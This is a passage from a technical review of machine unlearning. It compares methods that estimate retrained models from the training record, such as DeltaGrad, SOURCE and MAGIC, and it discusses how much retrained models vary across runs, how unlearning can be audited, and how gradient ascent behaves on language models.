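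In *SUPREME*, Andreou, Lanyon and colleagues (2026) make that fairer comparison. They trained a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer to recognise 105 celebrities, then used six approximate methods to remove all the photographs of one person. They repeated this for five people and ten random seeds. The average attack score came within 0.05 of the retrained model's score for every method on both networks. On the transformer, however, the distance to the retrained parameters ranged from 34 to 105 across methods. The attack scores did not distinguish methods that ended at very different distances, though Andreou and colleagues caution that the attack may have been too weak for this dataset.

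Distance was no better at separating the methods on ResNet-18. All six ended between 31.5 and 32.3 from the retrained model, although one recognised the removed person 89 percentage points more often than the retrained model did, and two recognised that person exactly as often. *Causal Unlearning in Collaborative Optimization* (2026) warns that distances between parameters mislead in networks with far more parameters than they need. On ResNet-18, the distances were probably similar because the original and retrained runs ended far apart and all six methods made edits that were small compared with that distance.

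## Tests of corrections computed from the training record

Subtracting a stored update leaves all the later updates unchanged. Several methods use the record of the training run to estimate how those later updates would have changed. They replace the averaged Hessians in the gap formula with estimates of the curvature. The test for each method is to retrain without some of the data and compare the result with the estimate.

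Many of these methods come from research on data attribution, which traces a model's predictions to the training examples that influenced them. Like unlearning, data attribution requires knowing what the model would have been if trained without those examples.

### Carrying a removed update through the later steps

Hara and colleagues define an example's SGD-influence as the difference that leaving it out of training makes to the parameters. To estimate it, they store the parameters, the learning rate η and the list of examples in the batch at every training step. They start with a vector v, the example's share of its batch's update, and for each later step replace v with v − ηHv, where H is the Hessian of the loss on that step's batch at the stored parameters. If the example recurs in every epoch, they repeat this for each occurrence and add the results.

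The method computes the product Hv without writing out the whole Hessian. Hv is the gradient of a single number, the dot product of v with the batch's gradient, so standard software can compute it by differentiating twice. Each product still takes at least as much computation as an ordinary gradient. Carrying one correction forward therefore takes at least as much computation as retraining over the same steps, and gives only an approximation.

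Running the calculation backwards saves work when there are many examples to compare, because one pass estimates how removing each training example would change a chosen quantity, such as the average loss on a validation set. Hara and colleagues take the gradient u of that quantity at the final parameters, then go back through the training record one step at a time. At each step, they take the dot product of u with the gradient of each example in the batch, scale it, and add it to the estimate for that example. They then replace u with u − ηHu and move to the step before.

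The stored parameters take up about as much space as a full log of updates for amnesiac unlearning. Either record can be computed from the other, since adding the updates so far to the starting parameters gives the parameters at any step. An owner who has logged every update and kept the training data could therefore compute this correction instead of subtracting updates.

To test the estimates, Hara and colleagues trained on 200 examples, then reran SGD from the same start with each example left out in turn. The table uses Kendall's tau to compare the estimated and actual rankings of the examples by their effect on validation loss. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. An influence function is an older estimate that uses only the final model and assumes that training reached a minimum.

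| Data | Logistic regression: SGD-influence | Logistic regression: influence function | Small network: SGD-influence | Small network: influence function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census records) | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| 20Newsgroups (forum posts) | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| MNIST (1s and 7s) | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.27 |

A tau of 0.95 means the estimate puts 97.5% of pairs of examples in the right order, while 0.45 means 72.5%. The drop for networks is large, given that they had only two layers of eight units and each test removed just 0.5% of the data.

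The theoretical guarantees are also weak. For strongly convex losses, the bound on the correction's error is at least 1.4 times the largest effect the example can have under the same assumptions, so making no correction has a smaller error bound. For non-convex losses, the bound grows exponentially with the square root of the number of steps.

Hara and colleagues also used the method to find harmful examples in the full MNIST and CIFAR-10 datasets. Removing the examples it picked out reduced test error, and tracing back through only the last epoch worked about as well as tracing back through all 20. But in the main results, they trained normally for 19 epochs and left the examples out only in the twentieth. That may be good enough for cleaning data, but the "retrained" model had already seen each removed example 19 times. The late removal also makes the success of the one-epoch version less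 surprising.

### Running the steps again with cheaper gradients

DeltaGrad, by Wu and colleagues, estimates the retrained model's parameters rather than the change in one quantity. During training, the owner saves the parameters and the gradient at every step, which takes about twice the storage of SGD-influence. After a deletion request, the method starts again from the initial parameters and computes a new sequence of parameters.

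Each step on the new path needs the gradient on the retain set, which is the gradient on all the data minus the part due to the forget set. The forget set is small, so DeltaGrad computes its part exactly at the new parameters. To approximate the gradient on all the data, it takes the gradient saved at the same step of the original run and adds an estimated Hessian times the difference between the new and old parameters. The Hessian estimate comes from L-BFGS, an optimisation method that estimates curvature from how gradients changed between points it has already visited. Small errors would build up, so DeltaGrad computes the full gradient exactly for the first steps and then at regular intervals.

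Each pair of points that L-BFGS uses here has one point from each run. Its estimate therefore approximates the average curvature between the runs, which is the quantity in the gap formula, while SGD-influence uses the curvature at the original run's position.

For strongly convex losses and full-batch training, Wu and colleagues prove that the distance between the corrected model and the retrained model shrinks faster than the share of data removed. Without correction, the distance shrinks only in proportion to that share. With random batches of B examples, the error bound has an extra term that depends on 1/B^(1/4) and does not shrink when fewer examples are removed. For a batch of 10,200, the size used in most of the experiments, 1/B^(1/4) is about 0.1, which is ten times the share removed in a 1% deletion. For a batch of 64, it is 0.35. Wu and colleagues leave smaller batches to future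 work.

In one experiment, 100 examples were deleted one after another from the training data of four logistic regression models. The datasets included Covtype, which has records of forest cover, HIGGS, which has simulated particle collisions, and RCV1, a collection of texts.

| Dataset | Distance from original to retrained | Distance from DeltaGrad to retrained | Speed-up over retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
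| MNIST | 0.0050 | 0.00014 | 2.5 |
| Covtype | 0.0070 | 0.00002 | 2 |
| HIGGS | 0.000025 | 0.0000017 | 1.8 |
| RCV1 | 0.0119 | 0.0000035 | 6.5 |

The correction removed between 93% and 99.97% of the verification error. Wu and colleagues also removed larger shares of the data at once, and the error stayed below 0.0001 for shares of up to 1%. With 20% of MNIST removed, the error was on the order of 0.001, while the uncorrected model was about 0.1 from the retrained one. Test accuracy was within 0.01 points of the retrained model's. DeltaGrad saved less time, taking 1.53 seconds compared with 2.27 for retraining.

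These are good results for removals of this size, but a regularised logistic regression is strongly convex. A test with ResNet-152, a large image classifier, trained only the last layer, so it was no harder in this respect. For deletions of up to 1%, the error in that test reached about 0.004, compared with 0.02 without correction.

The hardest model in the study was a network with one hidden layer of 300 units, which Wu and colleagues trained on MNIST with full-batch gradient descent. Its loss isn't convex everywhere, so they changed the method to compute a full gradient wherever the curvature looked negative or the estimated change in the gradient was suspiciously large. They also used full gradients for the first quarter of training and at every second step afterwards, so at least five eighths of the steps used full gradients. This limits the speedup over retraining to a factor of 1.6,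 and they measured 1.4. For more complicated models, they recommend using full gradients for up to half of the run, then at every second step or even every step, which would make DeltaGrad equivalent to retraining.

In *Machine Unlearning with Minimal Gradient Dependence for High Unlearning Ratios*, Huang, Che and colleagues (2024) also used logistic regression but got much worse results from DeltaGrad on three of the same datasets.

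| Test accuracy | 5% removed | 10% removed | 15% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, retraining | 85% | 82% | 79% |
| MNIST, DeltaGrad | 78% | 73% | 67% |
| Covtype, retraining | 78% | 77% | 77% |
| Covtype, DeltaGrad | 65% | 47% | 44% |
| HIGGS, retraining | 70% | 67% | 66% |
| HIGGS, DeltaGrad | 46% | 44% | 40% |

I can't reconcile this with the 20% test. Huang and colleagues used the same schedule of full gradients as Wu and colleagues, but lowered the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01. Their retrained MNIST model also lost six points between the 5% and 15% deletions. Removing random images from a set of 60,000 should hardly affect a logistic regression, so the two studies probably differ in something besides the share removed.

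Huang and colleagues propose correcting only the last ten steps, because they expect earlier effects to have faded. On MNIST their method reached 82%, 79% and 74%, closer to retraining than DeltaGrad was. But at their learning rate and regularisation strength, about 99.9% of an earlier effect could remain after ten steps in the flattest directions. The method may score well mainly because it changes the original model so little.

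In federated learning, a server could save more this way, because the clients' devices do the heavy computation. *FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022) adapts the same idea to removing malicious clients. The server stores the shared model and every client's update in each round of the original training. To recover from an attack, it restarts training without the malicious clients and uses a separate L-BFGS estimate for each remaining client to approximate what that client would have sent. In the paper's tests, using a single estimate for all clients, as an earlier detection method does, could leave the recovered model little better than random guessing.

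The clients still compute real updates in the first few rounds, the last few rounds and at regular intervals between them. The server also requests a real update from a client whenever any entry in that client's estimated update exceeds a threshold. In a test on MNIST with 40 malicious clients, a backdoor worked every time before recovery. FedRecover and training from scratch both reduced its success rate to 1%, with a test error of 7%, and FedRecover reduced the clients' work by 88% on average. FedRecover needs far more storage than subtracting a client, which only requires the server to keep one running sum, but it returns a working model.

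The last rounds of real training would restore accuracy anyway. Cao and colleagues prove a bound on the distance between parameters, but only for strongly convex losses.

### Summarising the run with a few checkpoints

Saving every step is impractical for a large model. According to Bae and colleagues, by 2024 no one had applied the full step-by-step calculation to a model with more than 300,000 parameters. Their method, SOURCE, needs only a handful of checkpoints, and they applied it to models of up to 120 million parameters, including the language model GPT-2.

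SOURCE divides training into segments, usually three, and treats the average gradient and Hessian as constant within each. It estimates these averages from six checkpoints. In a direction with curvature σ, an example's contributions over a segment of K steps then add up to its average gradient times

(1 − exp(−ηKσ)) / σ

divided by the size of the dataset. Where curvature is high, this is close to 1/σ however long the segment lasts, because old contributions fade as new ones arrive. Where curvature is near zero, it is close to ηK, the full sum with no fading. SOURCE then shrinks the result by the exponential factor for each later segment. With a single segment, the formula is approximately an influence function.

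SOURCE takes about six times as much computation as an influence function that uses the same approximate Hessian. A version that first averages the parameters within each segment takes about three times as much. By a rough count, the full version makes three passes over the training data for each checkpoint, or 18 in all, close to the 20 epochs of training in the experiment below.

In that experiment, Bae and colleagues trained small networks on about a tenth of FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images. They drew 100 random subsets, each containing half of the training data, and trained several networks on each subset with different random seeds. For each test image, they compared the predicted ranking of the subsets with the actual one. The average rank correlation was 0.46 for SOURCE and 0.30 for influence functions. Averaging SOURCE's estimates over ten separately trained models raised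 its correlation to 0.53.

Hydra scored 0.16 in the same test. Hydra's fast version sets all the later Hessians to zero, so its estimate is the same as subtracting each example's share of the stored updates. The test is therefore a rare direct comparison of plain subtraction with a correction for later steps. Subtraction did far worse, though even SOURCE's 0.46 is only a moderate correlation.

The correlation fell sharply for every method when the test removed only one example. The retrained networks had different seeds, and the differences between seeds can easily be larger than the effect of one example. Averaging over many retrained networks reduces this noise but requires much more training.

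### Differentiating through the whole run

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids the noise by fixing the starting parameters, the batch order and every other random choice, so retraining on the same data always produces the same model. It gives each training example a weight, normally 1, and represents deletion by setting that weight to 0. The final model's loss on a given test example is then a function of these weights. *MAGIC* computes the exact derivative of the loss with respect to each weight and predicts the effect of a deletion by adding up the derivatives for the deleted examples.

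The calculation runs backwards through training, as in SGD-influence, but it also passes through the optimizer state, so it can handle Adam. It saves only a small number of states, roughly proportional to the logarithm of the number of steps, and recomputes the rest as needed. In practice, the calculation for one test example takes three to five times as much computation as training the model.

When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of the training data, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96 for a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, compared with about 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, the correlation was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing. The predictions also had the right absolute size. The correlation fell as they removed more data, up to 20%.

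The Gemma result is the strongest of these for a language model, but it covers only fine-tuning. Ilyas and Engstrom trained Gemma with LoRA, which adjusts small added matrices instead of the model's own weights. The examples they removed were instruction-following data, not pretraining data.

MAGIC also requires smooth training, meaning that a small change in the weights on the data must not change the derivative much. Many standard training procedures fail this condition and must be modified. One simple remedy is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point. MAGIC then can't account for data used in those steps, so an owner who needs to delete such data would need another remedy.

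For a single deletion request, retraining takes less compute than MAGIC. Retraining requires about one training run and gives the answer for every test example. MAGIC is useful for comparing the effects of many possible deletions on a few predictions, because the derivatives for one test example can be reused for any forget set.

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) tries to share the computation across many predictions. It arranges the derivatives in a matrix, with a row for each prediction and a column for each training example, and estimates the matrix from a limited number of products with vectors. Each product combines either several predictions or several training examples, depending on which side the vector is on. Combining training examples is useful for unlearning, because multiplying by a vector that marks the forget set gives the estimated change in every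 prediction at once.

### Why the estimate gets worse as more data goes

Suppose a model is the average of n numbers, and that average is zero. Removing m numbers whose own average is a changes the model to −ma/(n − m). A first-order correction, which adds up the effect of each number as if it were the only one removed, gives −ma/n. It predicts 99% of the true change when 1% of the data is removed, 80% when 20% is removed, and 50% when 50% is removed. The correction falls short because it ignores the extra weight that each removal gives to the remaining numbers.

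In this example, the correction would rank different subsets of the same size perfectly, even with half the data removed. Rank correlation doesn't measure the size of the predicted changes, so a high score doesn't by itself mean that a correction would produce a model close to the retrained one.

In a neural network, the error also depends on which examples are removed together, because removing one may change how much another mattered, as with the texts on quantum computing. A first-order correction leaves out these interactions, and the number of pairs that could interact grows with the square of the number of examples removed. On CIFAR-10, going from 1% to 20% removed multiplies the number of images by 20, from 500 to 10,000, and the number of pairs by about 400, from about 125,000 to 50 million. Ilyas and Engstrom explain the same problem in terms of curvature. The loss is a curved function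 of the data weights, so a linear approximation made at the full dataset gets less accurate further from it.

DeltaGrad should work better for large removals because it recomputes the forgotten examples' gradients along the new path and updates its curvature estimate. That would fit its small error at 20% removal, although the conflicting results make me less confident.

Most of these tests remove examples at random, which is probably easier to correct for than a typical deletion request. 500 equal effects on a prediction add up to about 22 times one effect if their signs are random, but 500 times if they all have the same sign. Deleting everything about one person or subject is likely to be closer to the second case, so a correlation of 0.97 for random deletions of 1% may not hold when the deleted 1% consists of related examples.

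*GUDA* (2026) includes a test of this harder kind for image generation. The target is a model retrained without an entire group of images, such as an artistic style or one CIFAR-10 class (10% of that dataset). GUDA approximates this model by unlearning the group, so it doesn't have to assume that the effects of single images add up.

### One output and all the parameters

SOURCE, MAGIC and the backward form of SGD-influence each estimate how a deletion changes one chosen output. To first order, only parameter changes along that output's gradient affect it, so a correction can be right in that direction and wrong in all the others. For example, knowing that a deletion would raise the loss on one test question by 0.02 does not tell the owner which parameters to change.

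Even for a single input, the loss leaves out part of the prediction. A classifier's usual loss depends only on the probability it gives to the right class, so two models that both give "cat" a probability of 0.6 have the same loss on a photograph of a cat, even if one gives the remaining 0.4 to "dog" and the other to "lorry". *Loss is Not Behavior* (2026) instead studies the gap between the outputs of an unlearned model and a retrained one. It gives an exact formula for linear regression, but for nonlinear models it uses a local approximation, which is likely to be least accurate when the two models are far apart.

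Ilyas and Engstrom list near-perfect unlearning among the possible uses of MAGIC. One could attempt this by predicting the retrained model's outputs on many inputs, then fine-tuning the original model to match them. Each prediction takes as much compute as three to five training runs, so this would take far more compute than retraining unless many predictions can be handled more efficiently. The fine-tuned model would also match the retrained model on other inputs only to the extent that the chosen inputs represent them.

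DeltaGrad returns parameters, so it covers every output at once, but its best results are for convex models. The difference between predicting parameters and predicting losses also matters for certification. Wu and colleagues suggest adding noise to cover the error left after their correction, and the amount of noise depends on a bound on the distance between parameters. Even a high correlation between predicted and actual losses doesn't provide that bound.

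## Repeated training runs: how much retrained models differ from one another

The methods in the last section are meant to predict a single retrained model, but training twice on the same retain set usually produces two different models. A change far smaller than deleting a batch can be enough to make two runs diverge. Some of the difference between an original and a retrained model may therefore have little to do with the removed data, because any small disturbance at the same point in training would have had a similar effect.

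### Splitting a training run in two

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) introduced a test that later work still uses. They trained an image classifier for some number of steps, made two copies, and trained each copy to the end with its own random data order and random image alterations. They measured the error at 30 points on the straight line between the two final sets of weights. The barrier is the highest error on this line minus the average error at its ends. If the barrier was below 2 percentage points, they counted the two models as lying in the same low-error region, a property called linear mode connectivity.

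When copies of a network split at the random start of training, the error partway along the line between their final weights was as high as that of random guessing for all but the smallest network. This barrier disappeared once the copies shared the first 3% of the run for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, and the first 20% for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a much larger image dataset. Copies that split later also have less time to drift apart, but in a check on two of the networks, giving them the full training time after the split made no difference.

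This test can't show the effect of a single disturbance, because its copies receive different batches until the end. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) therefore gave both copies the same batches in the same order and changed one copy's weights once. One kind of change was the gradient of an extra batch, rescaled to a chosen length. Apart from the rescaling and the effect of momentum, this is like deleting a batch, because one run includes a training step that the other skips.

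For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a tiny change to a single weight at the start of training was enough to leave a barrier between the final models. After 0.5% of training, the same small changes produced much lower barriers, and after half of training, only a change about a tenth the size of the initial weights produced any barrier. A wider, shallower network and a slower increase in the learning rate at the start both reduced this early instability, but even together they did not remove it.

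### Rounding errors

The disturbance can be as small as a rounding error. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of addition, as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains. With three significant digits, for example, 1,000 + 4 + 4 is 1,000 if we add from left to right, because each 4 is lost in rounding, but 1,010 if we add the 4s first. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, and in some of their fastest routines the order can vary from run to run.

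Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained 100 ResNet-14 models on CIFAR-10 for each source of randomness, holding the other sources fixed. Two models that differed only in their random initial weights disagreed on 10.7% of test images on average. The figure was 10.6% for models that differed only in data order, and 10.5% for models that differed only in rounding in cuDNN, a library of GPU routines. Making cuDNN deterministic slowed it by about 15%.

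They also changed one initial weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent. After three epochs, the altered run was 10 percentage points more accurate than the original. Both ended at about 90%, but across 100 such runs the final models varied roughly as much as they did with any other source of randomness. Linear models, however, stayed close to the original path throughout training, which fits the earlier bounds for smooth convex losses.

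Varying two sources of randomness together seems to produce little more variation than varying either one alone. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the final loss of a language model with 300 million parameters had a standard deviation of 0.0076 when only the random initialization varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects were independent and additive, the standard deviation with both varying would have been about 0.0105. Each measured value comes from only five runs, so this is weak evidence by itself, but it agrees with the much larger experiment by Summers and Dinneen.

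### Large distances from small causes

Weight distances show the same pattern. Kwok and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, then fine-tuned copies of it on CIFAR-10, disturbing one copy at the very start.

| Size of the disturbance, relative to the initial weights | Final distance between the copies |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| 0.001% | 39.4 |
| 0.1% | 39.5 |
| 1% | 40.4 |

Making the disturbance a thousand times larger increased the final distance by less than 3%. The copies were far apart, but in all these cases the barrier between them was zero to two decimal places, so a straight path of low loss still connected them.

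This is a problem for any method that assumes the effect of a deletion is proportional to the removed update. If it were proportional, the last distance would have been a thousand times the first. Subtracting the stored update would hardly help, because the update is about as long as the original disturbance, which is tiny compared with 39. In the gap formula, PΔ is so much longer than Δ that subtracting Δ leaves almost the whole gap.

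Ilyas and Engstrom made training smoother for MAGIC by starting their calculation after a few hundred steps. This may have helped because a newly initialised network has probably passed its most unstable period by then.

If skipping a single step can move the weights about as far as a much larger change would, then a large verification error, or distance from the retrained model, does not necessarily mean that much of the forgotten data's influence remains.

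### Early and late, fresh and pretrained

Frankle and colleagues found that data order stopped affecting the barrier early in training, but Summers and Dinneen found that it kept affecting the accuracy of the final models. When they introduced randomness only after 50 of 500 epochs, final accuracy varied nearly as much as when training was random from the start. Both results can be right because two models on the same low-loss path can have the same average loss and still classify particular images differently. Kwok and colleagues found that even copies with no barrier between them differed in their internal representations.

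Other differences can also remain when the loss is flat along the line. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) repeated the splitting test with a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100 and also measured the curvature of the loss along the line. For copies that split fairly late, there was no longer a loss barrier, but the curvature was still higher between the two models than at the ends.

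A model's sensitivity to small disturbances doesn't always decrease steadily during training. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a 77-million-parameter language model for 5,000 steps. At each of several checkpoints, they made two copies of the model, added a disturbance of nominal size 10⁻⁵ to one, and continued training both on the same batches. The model was most sensitive at step 2,000.

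| 1,000 steps after the disturbance | Disturbed at step 2,000 | Disturbed at step 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between weights, relative to their length | 0.39–0.40 | below 0.015 |
| First-choice next tokens that differ | about 27% | 1–1.5% |
| Benchmark answers that stay the same | 87% | 99% |
| Generated texts that stay identical | 0% | 75% |

The models' average loss on new text differed by at most 0.06 nats (the usual unit of a language model's loss), so someone who compared only the losses would have missed most of the differences between the models. Generated text differs so much because one changed token alters the context for every token after it.

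Disturbing only Adam's running averages had about the same effect as disturbing the weights. So if training continues after a deletion, the uncorrected optimizer state discussed earlier could be enough to produce a very different model.

The learning rate probably explains much of the contrast between the two checkpoints. Across ten checkpoints, it had a correlation of 0.98 with how far apart the two copies' updates ended up, while Liu and colleagues' sensitivity score had a correlation of only 0.64. A model that looks stable late in training may just be taking smaller steps, so raising the learning rate could make it sensitive again.

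Pretrained models are usually more stable than fresh ones, though more pretraining does not always make them more stable. Liu and colleagues continued training OLMo-1B, a language model with about 1.5 billion parameters, after similar disturbances. After 1,000 steps, only 2.3% of its first-choice tokens had changed, but 36% of its generated texts had. When Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT, the most heavily pretrained checkpoint had the highest barriers on two of the five tasks. They saw a similar trend when they fine-tuned OLMo on mathematics problems. Weight distance also predicted the barrier poorly for BERT, although the two were closely correlated for small image classifiers.

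### Does it matter what the removed data said?

*Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) fixes the starting weights and the batch order so that any instability must come from a change in the data. But changing one weight might have driven the runs just as far apart, so this control alone can't isolate the influence of particular data. To test whether the content of the change matters, an experiment also has to include a disturbance with different content.

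*Learned, Then Lost* added a passage to one row of one batch, using three versions: accurate prose about a real person, matching prose about an invented person, and random characters. By the end of training, the models were far from their counterparts trained without the passage, at 44.1% of the typical distance between models with different seeds. But the barrier between them and their counterparts was only 3.0% of the barrier between models with different seeds.

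The barrier did not differ detectably between the true and invented passages. Random characters gave similar barriers, even though they changed the batch gradient by about 10% more. With eight seeds, the experiment could have missed small differences. Still, most of the final displacement seems to have come from changing the batch at all, since the model's advantage on the passage was no longer detectable.

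A typical deletion request removes more than one row, and the deleted examples may recur in every epoch. Their content should then matter more, because repeated updates can push the model in a consistent direction. For example, removing a whole class of images changes what a model can recognise, whatever the random seed.

### Networks with their units in a different order

Suppose a network has one input x and two hidden units. The first unit has an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 2, and the second has weights of 3 and 4. Swapping the two units together with their weights leaves the network's outputs unchanged but moves the weight vector from (1, 3, 2, 4) to (3, 1, 4, 2). The distance between these vectors is 4, compared with a length of about 5.5 for the original vector.

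This matters most when comparing networks trained from different random starts, because nothing makes corresponding units end up in the same positions. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) reports that reordering the units of independently trained networks can remove nearly all of the loss barrier between them. The raw distance between their weights therefore overstates how different the models are. If a study compares an unlearned model's error with that distance, the error will look too small.

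*Learned, Then Lost* reports that the relative distance was about 15 times the relative barrier. It calls this a lower bound because reordering would shrink the distance between seeds, which would raise the relative distance. But reordering would probably shrink the barrier between seeds too, which would raise the relative barrier above 3.0%, so the true ratio could be higher or lower than 15.

Reordered units are a less convincing explanation for the differences between two runs that share a starting point. Kwok and colleagues searched for a reordering that would align their disturbed copies, but found none that lowered the barriers between them. For BERT and the vision transformers, the search left every unit in place. A better search might succeed, but these copies probably computed different functions.

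### One retrained model or many

Suppose 60 of 100 retrained models classify a blurred photograph as a cat and 40 as a dog. An unlearned model that classifies it as a dog differs from most of them but is still a plausible result of retraining. If a researcher compared it with only one retrained model, its classification would count as right or wrong depending on which run they used.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) examines how removing data changes the whole distribution of outputs over training runs. This can reveal training examples that change how much the outputs vary between runs without changing their average. The formal definition of exact unlearning also compares distributions rather than single runs.

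Comparing unlearned models with retrained ones is difficult because it takes many runs. *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) proposes a measure called KLoM, which compares the distributions of the two groups' scores on individual examples. KLoM needs about 100 unlearning trials, while U-LiRA, an earlier test based on membership inference, generally needs about 2,000. A method that destroys the model can also get a nearly perfect U-LiRA score, but KLoM would detect the damage.

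Even comparing averages can take many runs. By a standard rule, an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two groups requires about 16(s/d)² runs in each group, where s is the standard deviation of single runs. In Summers and Dinneen's experiments, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.23 percentage points, so detecting a change of 0.1 points would take about 85 original and 85 retrained models.

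Fewer retrainings can still give a rough tolerance. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, taught invented facts to nine small language models and then trained reference models without some of those facts. When they retrained a reference model, the loss on reworded versions of individual facts shifted by as much as 0.93 nats at the 90th percentile. They treated differences smaller than this as indistinguishable from retraining variation. Of 322 unlearned models that had passed a test for leftover knowledge, only 28% were demonstrably within this tolerance of a model that had never learned the facts.

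### What the parameters can prove

In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue that parameters alone cannot prove that an owner did not use particular data, because training on other data could have led to nearly the same parameters. Comparing against more retrained models would not remove this limit. If unlearning only required that some permitted dataset could have produced the model, an owner might be able to claim to have unlearned data without changing the model at all. They conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a property of the procedure, and that outsiders need a way to check that the owner carried it out.

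*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) argues that definitions of unlearning based on a retrained model are generally impossible to audit. It instead proposes testing whether the outputs are statistically independent of the forgotten data.

Retraining on the retain set produces exactly one model if we specify the run completely, as Ilyas and Engstrom do for MAGIC. This means fixing every random choice and the arithmetic, and adding a rule for filling the gaps that deleted examples leave in their batches. It then doesn't matter that another dataset might have led to the original parameters. Predicting the retrained model perfectly for every seed would also give the distribution of retrained models, since we could collect the predictions over many seeds.

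This makes the distance to the retrained model well defined, so a researcher who controls both runs can measure it. An outsider who sees only the final parameters has no proof of how the owner obtained them. The measurement also applies to only one seed, and the same deletion under another seed may move the weights in a very different direction.

### Reporting the gap beside the spread

A study could report its main result as the distance from the unlearned model to a retrained model with the same start and order, beside three other distances:

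- From the original model to the same retrained model. The main result should be smaller than this.
- From the original model to a control run that skips an equal number of unrelated examples at similar points in training. This estimates how much of the gap would follow any disturbance of that size.
- Between retrained models with different seeds. This gives the spread that retraining itself produces.

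The verification errors in *Unrolling SGD*, for example, would be much easier to interpret beside the last two. *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models* (2021) used a similar design to study a different question. It trained 100 models, each with one example left out of the training data, and another 100 with different random starts.

The comparison should cover predictions as well as weights, and should report results on the forget set separately. When an owner removes a few images from CIFAR-10, the original model may disagree with a retrained one on about 10% of test images, just as two retrained models do. The original model would then pass a test of overall disagreement without any unlearning. Differences on the forgotten images, averaged over several seeds, are more likely to reveal any influence those images still have.

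Error bars should come from repeated training too. The usual ones reflect only the variation due to the choice of test questions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a language model with different seeds and found that the variation between training runs was about twice as large as that.

A tolerance based on the spread also becomes more lenient the more retrained models differ. In the study by Yang and Yeung, the models that met the recalibrated standard came mostly from the family whose retrained models varied most. Reporting the spread would let readers see whether an unlearned model passed because it was close to the retrained models or because they were far from one another.

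## Language models: the order of training and the choice of checkpoint

Developers usually train a language model in stages, for example on web text first, then on instructions, then on mathematics. Changing the order of the stages produces a different model. Yu and colleagues conclude that a single local unlearning rule, which uses only gradients computed on the forget set, generally can't bring all of these models to the same retrained model. Rezaei and colleagues report good results with a method that also uses a checkpoint from before the model was trained on the forget set.

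### Gradient ascent on two linear models

The proof is for linear regression with more parameters than examples. Training has two stages, A and B. Each stage fits its own data by least squares, with a penalty for moving away from the previous stage's parameters. Under mild assumptions about the data, running A then B almost never gives the same parameters as running B then A.

Both models then go through gradient ascent on the same forget set, which has k examples with inputs X (one per row) and labels y. Each step adds η times the gradient of the mean squared error, (2/k)Xᵀ(Xθ − y). Let d be the difference between the two models' parameters. Both steps contain the same y, so it cancels, and each step changes the difference to

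(I + M) d, where M = (2η/k) XᵀX

Ordinary training on a shared batch multiplies the difference d by I − ηH, and gradient ascent changes the minus sign to a plus. Because M has no negative eigenvalues, ascent enlarges the part of d that lies along the forget inputs and leaves the rest unchanged.

After enough steps, the average squared distance between the two models' predictions is at least a constant times (1 + ρ)^(2t), where t is the number of steps and ρ is an average of M's eigenvalues, weighted by how much of the initial difference lies along each eigenvector. If ρ is 0.05, the lower bound on the unsquared distance grows 131-fold in 100 steps. Once the squared distance exceeds 4ε, the two models can't both be within a squared distance of ε from the same retrained model.

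### How much of the growth comes from the method

Suppose a model has one parameter w and the forget loss is ½(w − 4)². The retrained model has w = 1, and two training orders end at w = 2 and w = 3. With η = 0.1, each ascent step increases a model's distance from 4 by 10%.

| Ascent steps | First model | Second model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.07 | 2.54 | 1.46 |
| 12 | −2.28 | 0.86 | 3.14 |
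| 40 | −86.5 | −41.3 | 45.3 |

The gap between the two models grows exponentially, but so does each model's distance from the retrained value. Gradient ascent on a squared loss would exponentially widen the gap between any two models that differ at all. If the gap grows 5% per step, a rounding error of one millionth reaches 1 after 283 steps. The exponential growth therefore comes from the instability of gradient ascent, and the order of training supplies only the initial difference.

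The order of training does affect when to stop. The first model passes the retrained value just after step 4, and the second just before step 12. An owner who knew both numbers could stop each model at the right point, but a rule that doesn't depend on training history must stop both after the same number of steps.

Language models don't train on a squared loss either. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) considers a linear classifier with the usual cross-entropy loss. Once the classifier gives the forgotten answer almost no probability, each ascent step has a roughly constant size, so the classifier diverges linearly. Two such classifiers take nearly identical steps, so the gap between them should almost stop growing.

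Although gradient ascent diverges only linearly, it quickly drove the model's general usefulness to zero in Zhang and colleagues' tests on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors. Their alternative, NPO, multiplies each example's ascent gradient by a weight that starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0 as the example becomes less likely than it was under the original model. They prove that NPO diverges exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent.

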